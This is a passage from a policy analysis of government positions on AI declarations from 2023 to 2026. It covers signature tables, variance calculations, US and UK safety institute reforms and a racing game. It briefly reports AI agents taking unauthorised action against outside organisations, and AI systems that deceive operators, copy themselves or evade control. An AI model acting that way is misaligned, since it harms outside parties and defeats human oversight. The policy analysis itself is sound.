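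Much of the dispute confuses whether Britain shared the United States' objections with whether it would have signed if the United States had. There is fairly good evidence that Britain mostly did not share those objections. It probably would have signed alongside the United States, though this is a guess. Britain largely agreed with the text and complained about what it omitted. Had the United States signed, Britain would have been the only G7 member not to, which would have made refusing much harder.

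Both answers are political, so the rival claim does not depend on which is right. But if Britain did follow the United States, the two refusals are closer to one observation than to two, just as the EU's 27 signatures are closer to one than to 27.

### Comparing culturally similar countries

China, India and Japan signed, which counts against a simple East–West divide, though *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) reports that China's signature surprised some observers. The signatures of other English-speaking countries are stronger evidence against a cultural explanation. Australia and Singapore, which are also close to the United States on the survey measure, signed, as did Canada, Ireland and New Zealand. It is hard to think of a trait that Americans share with the British but not with Canadians, Australians, New Zealanders or the Irish, and that would explain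 the refusal in Paris when both countries had agreed to the declarations at Bletchley and Seoul.

Britain and the United States may not have been the only countries to refuse. ÓhÉigeartaigh wrote that several others from the Bletchley process had also refused by the end of the day. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey agreed to the Bletchley declaration but are missing from Canada's list of signatories. They may have refused, or they may have sent nobody with the authority to sign. If they did refuse, the countries that rejected the statement had even less culture in common.

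The same comparisons also rule out some simple political explanations. Fear of American tariffs cannot alone explain a refusal to sign, because the EU was exposed to them and signed, as did Canada, which sells most of its exports to the United States. A change of government is not enough either, since Indonesia and the Netherlands both changed governments between Bletchley and Paris and still signed. China and France also signed, although both host companies that build advanced AI, so hosting such companies is not a sufficient explanation. Any political explanation therefore has to be about what a particular new government wanted and how much it minded differing from Washington.

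### What a refusal reveals about fear of catastrophe

The statement contained no measure against catastrophic risk, so in the earlier inequality, p × r × V > C, the share of the risk removed (r) was close to zero. That made the left-hand side close to zero whether a government put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% or 20%. Whether a government signed is therefore weak evidence of how likely or how bad it thinks a catastrophe would be.

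A government might even refuse to sign because it was very worried about catastrophic risk and did not want to endorse a text that pushed the danger aside. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that wants much stricter control of advanced AI, urged countries not to sign, calling the statement vague and unambitious. Tasioulas and his co-authors, by contrast, welcomed the move away from talk of existential threats and regretted the British and American refusals. Other critics saw the refusal as a retreat from safety. Andrew Dudfield, of the fact-checking charity Full Fact, said that Britain was risking its credibility as a leader in safe AI.

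A government's view of the danger has to be inferred from evidence other than whether it signed. Kyle has said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and that governments must do whatever it takes to avoid it. Vance suggested in Paris that large companies ask for safety rules partly to keep out competitors. These remarks suggest that the two governments saw the danger quite differently, even though neither signed.

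## Signatures and votes on AI declarations, 2023 to 2026

Only a longer record can show whether the refusals in Paris were typical of the United States and Britain. The table below covers seven occasions on which the United States, Britain and China could each sign a text about AI or vote on one. Three were summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series that the Netherlands and South Korea started. Another was a UN General Assembly vote on who should sit on a new scientific panel on AI.

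| Occasion | United States | Britain | China | Catastrophic harm or loss of control in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM, The Hague, February 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Neither |
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Both |
| REAIM, Seoul, September 2024 | Yes | Yes | No | Weapons of mass destruction; human control over nuclear weapons |
| Paris, February 2025 | No | No | Yes | Neither |
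| REAIM, A Coruña, February 2026 | No | Yes | No | Loss of control |
| UN panel vote, 12 February 2026 | No | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Neither |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Neither |
| **Total** | **4 of 7** | **6 of 7** | **5 of 7** | |

Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* counts 57 states in favour at the 2023 summit in The Hague, including every permanent member of the Security Council except Russia, which the organisers had not invited. The South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* reports that China and the United States both signed. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) wrongly gives the impression that China stayed out that year as well as at the next military summit, in Seoul. In Seoul, the United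 States was among the 61 signatories and China was among the 30 countries that attended without endorsing the text, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit*. DW confirms that Britain also signed in Seoul.

The UN votes of Britain and China are the least certain entries in the table. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* gives a result of 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions, but names only the countries that voted against (the United States and Paraguay) or abstained (Tunisia and Ukraine). Britain and China almost certainly voted for the panel, because both had representatives in the room who advised it on how to do its work, but they could in theory be among the 72 member states missing from the count.

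### How the texts treat catastrophe

The Bletchley Declaration is the most explicit of the seven texts about catastrophic risk. The UK government's copy mentions both catastrophic harm and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning AI systems that do not do what people want.

The military texts became more specific over time. In The Hague, the REAIM (2023) call to action addressed unreliable systems, human oversight and unintended escalation. In Seoul, the REAIM (2024) blueprint stressed the need to stop AI from helping states or terrorists acquire weapons of mass destruction, and to keep humans in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons. In A Coruña, REAIM (2026) listed loss of control among the risks of military AI. It also warned that rapid advances, perhaps as far as artificial superintelligence, could outpace methods for checking that systems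 are reliable.

The A Coruña text does not mention nuclear weapons. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, calls the omission unsurprising because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they use their arsenals. That can't be the whole explanation, since the United States, Britain and France had all accepted the passage on nuclear weapons in the Seoul blueprint.

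China had not accepted the blueprint, but two months later it reached its understanding with the United States on human control of nuclear weapons, which the UN General Assembly noted in a resolution the following year. A government that declines to sign a text may therefore still agree with its most important provision. China may have objected to another paragraph or to the forum; at the 2023 summit, it had recommended working through the UN.

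### Splitting the variance

To apply the variance formula, score each yes as 1 and each no as 0. There are 15 yeses in 21 cells, an average of 0.714, so

total variance = 15/21 × 6/21 = 0.204

The countries' own averages are 4/7, 6/7 and 5/7, and the overall average is 5/7, so

between-country variance = (1/3) × [(1/7)² + (1/7)² + 0²] = 0.0136

Differences between the countries therefore make up 0.0136 / 0.204, or about 7%, of the variation. The other 93% is within countries.

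Even if the country made no difference, chance would usually produce a small between-country share. Suppose we dealt the 15 yeses and 6 noes at random, seven to each country. The between-country share would average (n − 1)/(nm − 1) for n countries and m occasions, which is 2/20, or 10%, here. About five in six such deals would separate the countries at least as much as the real record does, so these seven occasions give no evidence that the three countries differ in their usual willingness to sign.

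That fits the political claim, but it is weak evidence because a real difference between countries could easily go unnoticed with so few cases. Chance would have been an unlikely explanation only if one country had accounted for at least five of the six refusals.

Differences between the occasions account for 38% of all the variation, compared with an average of 30% in shuffled cards. The rest of the 93%, a little over 55%, is left for changes specific to one country, compared with 60% in shuffled cards. None of these figures is far enough from chance to point to a cause.

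The timing of countries' decisions is more informative than how often they said yes. The United States said yes on all three occasions under Biden and on one of four under Trump. In February 2026 alone, it stayed out of the A Coruña text on the 5th, voted against the UN panel on the 12th and had endorsed the New Delhi declaration by the 21st. China stayed out of the first and supported the other two. Neither country changed its government or its moral tradition in those 16 days, so the texts and forums must have mattered. Trump's return could explain why the United States became more selective, but not, by itself, which texts it chose to support.

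### Adding Canada and the Seoul ministerial statement

The seven chosen occasions leave out one of the most relevant texts, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). It came from the civilian summit in May 2024, four months before the military summit in the same city. The statement recognises that AI could pose "severe risks" by helping non-state actors to build chemical or biological weapons, though it never uses the word "catastrophic". It also covers systems that might evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations and the EU signed, including the United States, Britain and Canada. China attended the summit but did not sign.

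Canada signed at Bletchley and in Paris, endorsed the military texts of 2024 and 2026, and is on the list the AI Impact Summit (2026) published in New Delhi. It also joined an EU statement welcoming the UN panel, so it very probably voted for the panel. Its position in The Hague is less certain, because Just Security does not name all 57 supporters. The next table assumes that Canada was one of them.

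| Cases | Yes answers | Between-country share | Average share by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original three countries and seven occasions | US 4, Britain 6, China 5 | 7% | 10% |
| With the Seoul ministerial statement | US 5, Britain 7, China 5 | 7% | 9% |
| With Canada | US 4, Britain 6, China 5, Canada 7 | 15% | 11% |
| With both | US 5, Britain 7, China 5, Canada 8 | 15% | 10% |
| Original countries, without the military summits | US 2, Britain 3, China 4 | 22% | 18% |
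| Original countries, only the texts that name a danger | US 3, Britain 4, China 1 | 44% | 18% |

Adding the Seoul statement barely changes the result, while adding Canada roughly doubles the between-country share. If Canada did not support the 2023 text, the two 15% figures fall to 7% and 8%. But the extra variation is poor evidence for a cultural explanation, because the widest gap among the four countries is between Canada and the United States, the culturally closest pair on the survey measure.

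The last two rows lead to opposite conclusions about China's support for international cooperation on AI. Without the military summits, China is the most supportive of the three countries, with a yes every time. On the four texts that name a danger of catastrophic scale (Bletchley, the Seoul ministerial statement and the military texts of 2024 and 2026), it is the least supportive, with Bletchley as its only yes.

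The 44% is the best evidence in the record for a stable difference between the countries, and it comes from the texts closest to the subject. However, it depends on only 12 cells, and random shuffling would produce a gap at least as large about one time in five. It also depends on which texts are counted. The General Assembly's 2025 resolution on AI and nuclear weapons warned that errors by AI could have "catastrophic outcomes", such as the accidental use of a nuclear weapon. RSIS reports that every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained. Counting these responses as a no for all three countries lowers the share from 44% to 25%.

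Even if the difference is real, culture is a doubtful explanation for it. South Korea is closer to China than to the United States on the survey measure, but it supported all four texts, most of which China declined. South Korea had its own reasons to sign, since it hosted two of the meetings and helped found the military series. But it was not simply copying its American ally, because it endorsed the A Coruña text and the United States did not. Japan and Singapore signed at least three of the four. This split, with South Korea, Japan and Singapore on Britain's side and China on the other, looks more like a divide between political systems or alliances than between Eastern and Western values.

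### Why governments held back

The US representative, who had asked for the recorded vote, objected to the UN panel on grounds of authority and did not say that the dangers of AI were exaggerated. She called the panel and an associated dialogue on AI governance a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to return to its core missions and not to regulate or stifle technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

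The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that the Assembly had created the panel by consensus six months earlier. Trump was already president then. The United States may have changed its mind, but a text passes by consensus if nobody asks for a vote, so it may also have disliked the panel from the start and objected only once the panel had members.

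Ukraine abstained because of the Russian nominee to the panel, not because of AI or the UN's authority. Its representative supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the nominee, who he said had close links with Russian institutions and managed a leading state-owned bank. Counting the abstention as weak support for cooperation on AI would be a mistake, because it reflects the war with Russia.

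In A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed on the day. Dawn reported that, according to several delegates, tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements. RSIS mentions the fear that the United States would annex Greenland. The list of signatories in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45 states, and it does not fit this account very neatly. It includes Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Denmark, to which Greenland belongs. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which border Russia and rely on American protection, are missing. They had more reason than most to avoid a document that Washington had declined to sign, but linking them to the delegates' remarks is a guess, because the delegates did not say which countries they meant.

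There are two other explanations for the low number. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research who advised on the process, said some countries were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while their adversaries remain unrestricted. Any of these causes, or several together, could explain the American and Chinese refusals.

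### How much a signature is worth

One objection to counting signatures and votes is that signing commits a government to little, since none of the texts creates a legal duty. RSIS's *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) argues that the Seoul military blueprint will not advance the governance of military AI unless countries commit resources to it. On the four-step scale of support for cooperation, almost every yes in the record belongs to the second step, signing a statement. The UN vote is a partial exception because it helped to set up a joint body, but voting for a list of 40 experts is a much smaller commitment than paying for their work.

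If signing is so easy, a government's support for a declaration is weak evidence of how concerned it is about AI risk. Refusal should be stronger evidence, since it usually brings some embarrassment. But the reasons that governments and delegates have given for holding back, which range from the UN's mandate to a Russian banker, are mostly not about how dangerous AI is. Signatures and votes are better evidence of whom a government is willing to be seen agreeing with than of how concerned it is.

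Events after the Seoul ministerial statement support the objection. The signatories planned to identify thresholds at which the risk from an AI model would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The Paris statement does not mention any thresholds, even though France, the host, had signed in Seoul.

The Seoul signatories also resolved to "work together to advance future evidence-based reports on AI risk", having just welcomed the interim version of what became the International AI Safety Report. The Biden administration signed for the United States, and so promised to support the series. That promise does not show whether the Trump administration backed the 2026 edition. The Trump administration's hostility to global governance does not settle the question either, because a scientific assessment imposes no rules on anyone. The answer would have to come from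 the US government or the people who run the report. It would be a better test than another signature, because it would show whether a commitment outlasted the government that made it.

A second objection is, correctly, that the texts are too different to compare. Rejecting a 28-paragraph document on warfare is different from rejecting a list of experts, yet both are scored as 0. February 2026 shows how much such differences can matter. But the objection barely affects comparisons between countries on the same occasion, because they all faced the same text.

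### Whether New Delhi's text was emptied first

A declaration that everyone signs may have had its contentious parts removed beforehand. The New Delhi Declaration is the obvious case to check. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives the final count, and the signatories include both countries that voted against the UN panel.

The declaration covers access to AI, economic growth, skills, scientific research and energy efficiency. It does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". Its section on secure and trusted AI only recognises the importance of security, voluntary measures led by industry, and policies that allow innovation. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the short document.

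Apart from a general call for international cooperation, the declaration avoids the wording that reportedly put the Americans off in Paris, such as "inclusive", "sustainable" and references to the United Nations. It twice promises to respect national sovereignty or national laws. A declaration written to win the Trump administration's signature would probably have been similar.

It is harder to tell whether anyone removed stronger passages. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) that delegates had discussed loss of control and other risks "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but that these risks did not reach the official outcome. The declaration also came out a day later than expected, which suggests some late bargaining. But the hosts had planned a summit about the benefits of AI, so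 the risks may never have been in the draft. Proving that passages were removed would require an earlier draft, like the one that EU governments received before the Paris summit.

Neither document contained any measure against catastrophic risk, yet the same American administration refused the Paris statement and endorsed the later declaration. The administration's dislike of multilateral governance, rather than its view of the danger, can explain the difference.

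Removing New Delhi from the original calculation raises the between-country share only from 7% to 8%, because all three countries agreed there and so their positions did not differ. The three also agreed on a substantive text at Bletchley, where they accepted a declaration that named both catastrophic harm and problems of control. They have not all accepted such a text on any later occasion in this record.

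## How a change of government changes a country's position

The United States became more selective about AI declarations after Trump replaced Biden in January 2025. Civil servants follow their existing instructions until someone changes them. To change the country's position, a new government therefore has to cancel old orders, replace officials, give institutes new tasks and send diplomats abroad with new instructions. The Trump administration did all of this in about six months. Britain also changed governments between the Bletchley and Paris summits, but its new ministers changed less, and the election may not have been the reason for those changes.

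### The American orders

Biden signed his main order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. The purpose section of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) lists fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, harm to workers, weaker competition and risks to national security, so catastrophic risk was one concern among many. The order also used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make developers of the most powerful models tell the government about their training runs and share safety test results.

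An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch, and a successor can cancel it without asking Congress. Before taking office, Trump promised to cancel Biden's AI order, as Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* reported, and he did so on 20 January 2025. The revocation was item (ggg) in a long list of cancelled orders, according to a legal note on CounselStack. The same note shows that Trump left a second Biden order in force until July, when he replaced it. Biden had signed that order six days before the inauguration to speed up the building of AI infrastructure.

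Revoking an order does not undo what agencies have already done to carry it out. Trump dealt with this in a second order on 23 January. The text in the Federal Register (2025) makes it American policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Three of his advisers had to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind any action that was, or might be, inconsistent with the new policy, as far as the law allowed. If this took time, they had to offer every available exemption until it was finished. The order gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda and the advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

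The January order criticizes barriers to innovation and "ideological bias or engineered social agendas", but does not mention catastrophic risk. An official reading it would have known that work on bias was at risk, but would have had to guess whether work on biological weapons was too.

### Officials, diplomats and the institute

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to test models and write guidance on their risks. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, according to NBC News' *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute*. Axios (2025) reported that the Trump administration did not invite the institute's staff to the Paris summit and, the following week, was preparing to include them in its mass dismissals of probationary employees.

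The planned dismissals are weaker evidence of hostility to AI safety than they seem. The administration was targeting probationary staff across the federal government, and most of the institute's staff were probationary because the institute was new. Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, whose department includes NIST, had praised NIST's AI work at his confirmation hearing (Fortune, 2025). Leaving the staff out of the Paris delegation was a more deliberate choice, although that summit had little to do with their work.

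The United States declined to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration 22 days after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025. At that point his administration's AI action plan was five months away, and the US AI Safety Institute still had its old name and tasks. A country's diplomatic position can therefore change before its domestic policy does, because declining to sign requires no new law, budget or staff.

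The institute's tasks changed in stages. In early March, NIST sent a new agreement to the institute's outside research partners. Biometric Update reported that NIST told them to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives. On 3 June, Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The consortium of outside partners dropped "safety" from its name a year later, according to The National (2026).

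The centre had existed to understand the risks of AI, but Lutnick's statement also gave it the task of opposing other countries' AI rules. According to the US Department of Commerce, the centre was to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and to ensure "US dominance" of international AI standards.

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. In a statement at the front, Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Under the plan, the government is to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies, but also to lead in evaluating the national security risks of frontier models and to invest in biosecurity.

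### The British institute

Britain's institute began under Rishi Sunak's Conservative government in November 2023. At its launch, the UK government said it would explore all the risks, from bias and misinformation to "humanity losing control of AI completely". The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set four priorities for its tests:

- capabilities that could help attackers, including in cybercrime, biology and chemistry
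- effects on society, such as biased outputs, discrimination, manipulation and loss of privacy
- how well a system's safeguards resist people who try to break them
- abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving human operators or making copies of itself

Labour won power in July 2024 and kept the AI Safety Institute's name until 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that it was now the AI Security Institute. It would gain a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, also quoted Kyle as saying that the institute's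 work "won't change".

Those two statements are hard to reconcile, because the 2023 paper listed bias among the institute's priorities. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that the focus had been on security "from the start". That may have been true of how its staff spent their time, but the published remit covered both safety and security.

The new name uses a security framing, which presents AI risk as a threat from criminals or hostile states. A safety framing also covers accidents and loss of control. The press release used the security framing throughout and did not mention loss of control. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) raised that risk again in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee. He cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report's warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and said Britain could not afford to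 ignore this. He also said other teams in his department would handle bias, through a funding competition on fairness and work on AI assurance.

### Comparing the old and new tasks

The table compares the British institute's 2023 remit with the research topics it has published since it was renamed, and with the tasks in Lutnick's June 2025 statement.

| Task | Britain, 2023 | Britain, after the renaming | United States, June 2025 |
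|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| AI that manipulates people | Yes | Yes | Only foreign influence through rivals' systems |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | No, moved elsewhere in the department | Not named |
| Freedom of speech | Not named | Explicitly excluded | Lutnick objected to "censorship" |
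| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not named | Yes, with a new team | Not named |
| Assessing rival countries' AI | Not named | Not named | Yes |
| Opposing foreign regulation | No | No | Yes |

In Britain, the AI Security Institute kept every task that concerns catastrophic risk. It has listed as concerns people's misuse of AI "escalating out of control" and systems that take harmful action without meaningful human oversight. In a post about its alignment team's research agenda, it wrote that "no known technical mitigations are reliable past AGI" (artificial general intelligence), a blunter warning than anything in the 2023 remit. In 2026, it reported on its website that it had £66 million a year in funding, more than 100 technical staff, and research on whether AI systems can copy themselves or evade attempts to control them.

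The AI Security Institute also continued its tests on weapons and hacking. In December 2025 it published a report on two years of these tests, covering cyber, chemistry and biology. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the institute's testers now needed several hours, instead of minutes, to find a general way round a model's safety rules.

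A list of research topics does not show how much effort goes into each. The new crime team could have drawn people away from other work, and the published budget is a single total. Still, the institute built a team to work on loss of control, which it is unlikely to have done if it had lost interest in the subject.

Dropping its work on bias was a real loss to the institute, even if other officials took over some of it. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. A biased recruitment tool can seriously harm many people, but that harm is not catastrophic in the sense used here.

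Ruling out freedom of speech as a focus looks more like a message than a change, because it had not been one of the four priorities. The American action plan also publicly gives up something the government had scarcely been doing. It tells NIST to remove references to misinformation from its guide to managing AI risk, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that the guide does not specifically mention misinformation.

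### How much American policy changed

The American changes went further because they ended a policy on catastrophic risk. Biden's order had required developers to report training runs and test results, and that requirement ended when Trump revoked the order. Any testing by CAISI depends on voluntary agreements, so developers can decline it.

Much of the testing still survived. In his statement, Lutnick told CAISI to evaluate "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that guidance, testing and evaluation would continue. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the centre as continuing the institute's core mission under a new name. The group had reason to describe it that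 way because it wanted the work to survive. But Public Knowledge's *President Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark*, which criticises the plan as "action without vision", also credits it with continuing important work on evaluation and control.

Loss of control is the hardest part to judge. Lutnick's statement mentions "covert, malicious behavior" only in connection with rival countries' systems. The word "demonstrable" could also exclude dangers that nobody has yet observed, which in mid-2025 included most scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Yet the July plan supports research on control and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. LawAI, a legal research institute, welcomed both and thought the interpretability measures would probably help make frontier AI secure. Loss of control seems to have moved from the government institute's central tasks to a research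 programme with a mainly military justification.

Some of the language of dominance was a stronger version of an old aim, since Biden had issued a memorandum on "advancing the United States' leadership" in AI in October 2024. But a country can lead a joint effort, and it has less reason to join one if it wants unchallenged dominance. CAISI's diplomatic task suggests that officials were meant to take the goal of dominance seriously.

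The four-step scale of support for cooperation measures only what a government does with others, so it does not capture most of the continuity in American testing. A government can keep checking whether models help people make biological weapons while refusing to sign anything about the danger, which is roughly what the United States did in 2025. Its willingness to cooperate fell much further than its interest in the risks.

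### Whether the British election caused the British change

In Britain, Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, which was stricter than anything the Conservatives had enacted. If the change of party had an immediate effect, it was a move toward safety. This timing does not fit well with the usual account, in which two new governments, including Britain's, both moved away from safety.

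The Labour government renamed the institute seven months after its election but only 25 days after Trump's inauguration. Fortune found Kyle's remarks very similar to Vance's speech in Paris. Kyle said the new name matched what the public expected of such a body. He may have believed this, but it does not explain why he acted that week. Domestic politics could explain the timing. Labour had published its plan for AI-driven growth in January, and the press release presented the renaming as a way to build public confidence in AI so that more people would use it.

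The change of government in Washington therefore probably influenced the British institute's new name, but there is little sign that it influenced the research. Britain's tone also remained different from Washington's. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a written statement to Parliament, Kyle wanted "the democratic world rallying together to maintain our leadership in AI". He still treated AI as a contest, but one in which Britain needs allies.

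### The British position in October 2026

By late 2026, British ministers were talking about loss of control as openly as the Conservatives had in 2023. In a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, AI minister Kanishka Narayan told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026) links the warning to incidents earlier that year in which OpenAI's agents took unauthorised action against outside organisations.

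Reports differ on what the government will do about it. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* says that ministers will amend a cyber security bill to help protect organisations from "loss-of-control" risks, including through the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. Tech.eu says only that the government is exploring stronger protections in the bill, which is probably right. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute found "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She added that any duty to report incidents might fall only on the hospitals and utilities that suffer them.

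In September, Alex Sobel MP introduced a much stronger proposal in Parliament, a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. But it is a private member's bill, as Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains, and such bills rarely become law without the government's support. The binding rules that Labour promised in 2024 are still not in place.

Britain's position also depends on decisions it does not control, because its institute tests American models under voluntary agreements. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until it had completed a review. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that the institute has since gained access to the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked about this, Narayan said that a country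 relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had already argued in April that Britain should reduce such dependence. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*, she wanted to make the country indispensable in a few parts of the industry and said this did not mean isolation. In late 2026, Britain takes catastrophic risk seriously, pays for one of the main bodies studying it and still favours working with other countries, but it has not yet placed a binding duty on the companies it is worried about.

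### Four countries where leaders changed

Indonesia and the Netherlands signed the Paris statement on AI despite their changes of government. Canada, Germany, Japan and South Korea all changed leaders in 2025, and none turned against international statements on AI the way the United States did.

South Korea is the best test, because power passed to the opposing party. Yoon Suk Yeol, a conservative, co-hosted the Seoul summit in May 2024. He lost office in April 2025 after declaring martial law, and Lee Jae-myung of the liberal Democratic Party won the election in June. Lee's government let the country's AI Basic Act, which places safety duties on developers of very large models, take effect in January 2026, though it delayed fines by at least a year. In February it endorsed the A Coruña text, which names loss of control. It took both steps even though Lee wanted to make the country one of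 the world's top three AI powers, an ambition that might have led him to resist safety commitments.

In Germany, Friedrich Merz's Christian Democrats replaced Olaf Scholz's Social Democrats as the leading party in May. Germany signed in Paris under Scholz and in A Coruña under Merz. This is weaker evidence than it seems that positions survive a change of government, because the Social Democrats stayed on as the junior partner and EU law binds any German chancellor. Merz did want lighter rules. In November he and the French president called for a delay to the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk uses such as recruitment, but these are separate from the Act's duties on large-scale risks.

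Canada and Japan changed leaders without changing the party in charge. Mark Carney succeeded Justin Trudeau, a fellow Liberal, in March 2025. His new AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation and more on economic benefits, a position similar to Kyle's. Even so, Canada endorsed the A Coruña and New Delhi texts, and its AI safety institute kept its name through 2025.

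Japan is the least informative case because Sanae Takaichi replaced Shigeru Ishiba only in October 2025, which leaves little record to compare. Her government adopted a national AI plan that December under a law passed while Ishiba was in office, so it was at least building on his policy. The previous change of leader, from Fumio Kishida to Ishiba in October 2024, also made no obvious difference. Japan agreed to the Bletchley declaration under Kishida and signed the Paris summit statement under Ishiba.

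These cases do not refute the political claim, because the main parties in the four countries did not disagree much about signing statements on AI. In Canada and Germany, the new leaders changed the tone of domestic policy, as Labour did in Britain, but not how their countries behaved at summits.

The claim that elections matter when the parties disagree would be circular if every change of position counted as proof that they disagreed. The evidence of disagreement therefore has to come from before the election, or at least before the change. In the American case it does, because Trump had promised to repeal Biden's order before he took office. In Britain, Labour's manifesto would have led an observer in 2024 to expect stricter rules on AI companies, but two years later they had not appeared.

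The legal form of the old policy also mattered. Biden's order and the American institute both rested on the president's authority, so Trump could undo the order in a day and redirect the institute in a few months. Before he took office, groups representing Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and dozens of other companies had asked Congress to make the institute permanent, according to Bloomberg Government, but Congress had not done so. South Korea's rules were in a statute that both main parties, including Lee's own, had voted for in December 2024, and he would have needed the legislature to repeal it.

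## How rivalry affects what a great power will say about the risk

The United States and China were rivals throughout the period from Bletchley to late 2026, so rivalry alone cannot explain why the American position changed in 2025. But successive governments of the same country may disagree about how much it would gain by winning, and about whether the other side is trying to win at all. A simple game shows how important those two judgements are, and why a great power's public statements about catastrophic risk may not match what its leaders believe.

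### A game between two states

In an example with invented numbers, two states each decide whether to race to build more powerful AI or to hold back. They have the same values and the same information, so culture does not affect the result. If one state races alone, it gains 10 and the other loses 10. If both race, these effects cancel out. Racing also brings some chance of a catastrophe, in which each state would lose 100.

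Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 5% if one state races and 8% if both do. A state that races alone can expect 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 5, and the state it leaves behind can expect −10 − 5 = −15. The table gives one state's expected result in each case, first with these risks and then with risks of 15% and 20%.

| | Risks of 5% and 8% | Risks of 15% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither state races | 0 | 0 |
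| This state races alone | 5 | −5 |
| Only its rival races | −15 | −25 |
| Both race | −8 | −20 |

At the lower risks, racing is each state's best choice whatever the other does. A state that races gets 5 instead of 0 if its rival holds back, and −8 instead of −15 if its rival races. Both therefore race and get −8, although each would get 0 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the problem the Dutch defence minister described in A Coruña.

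At the higher risks, a state that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too, because racing alone would now cost it 5. But a state that expects its rival to race should still race, since −20 is better than −25. Restraint holds only as long as each trusts the other. If q is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is the better choice when

−25(1 − q) > −5q − 20(1 − q)

which is true only if q is more than one half.

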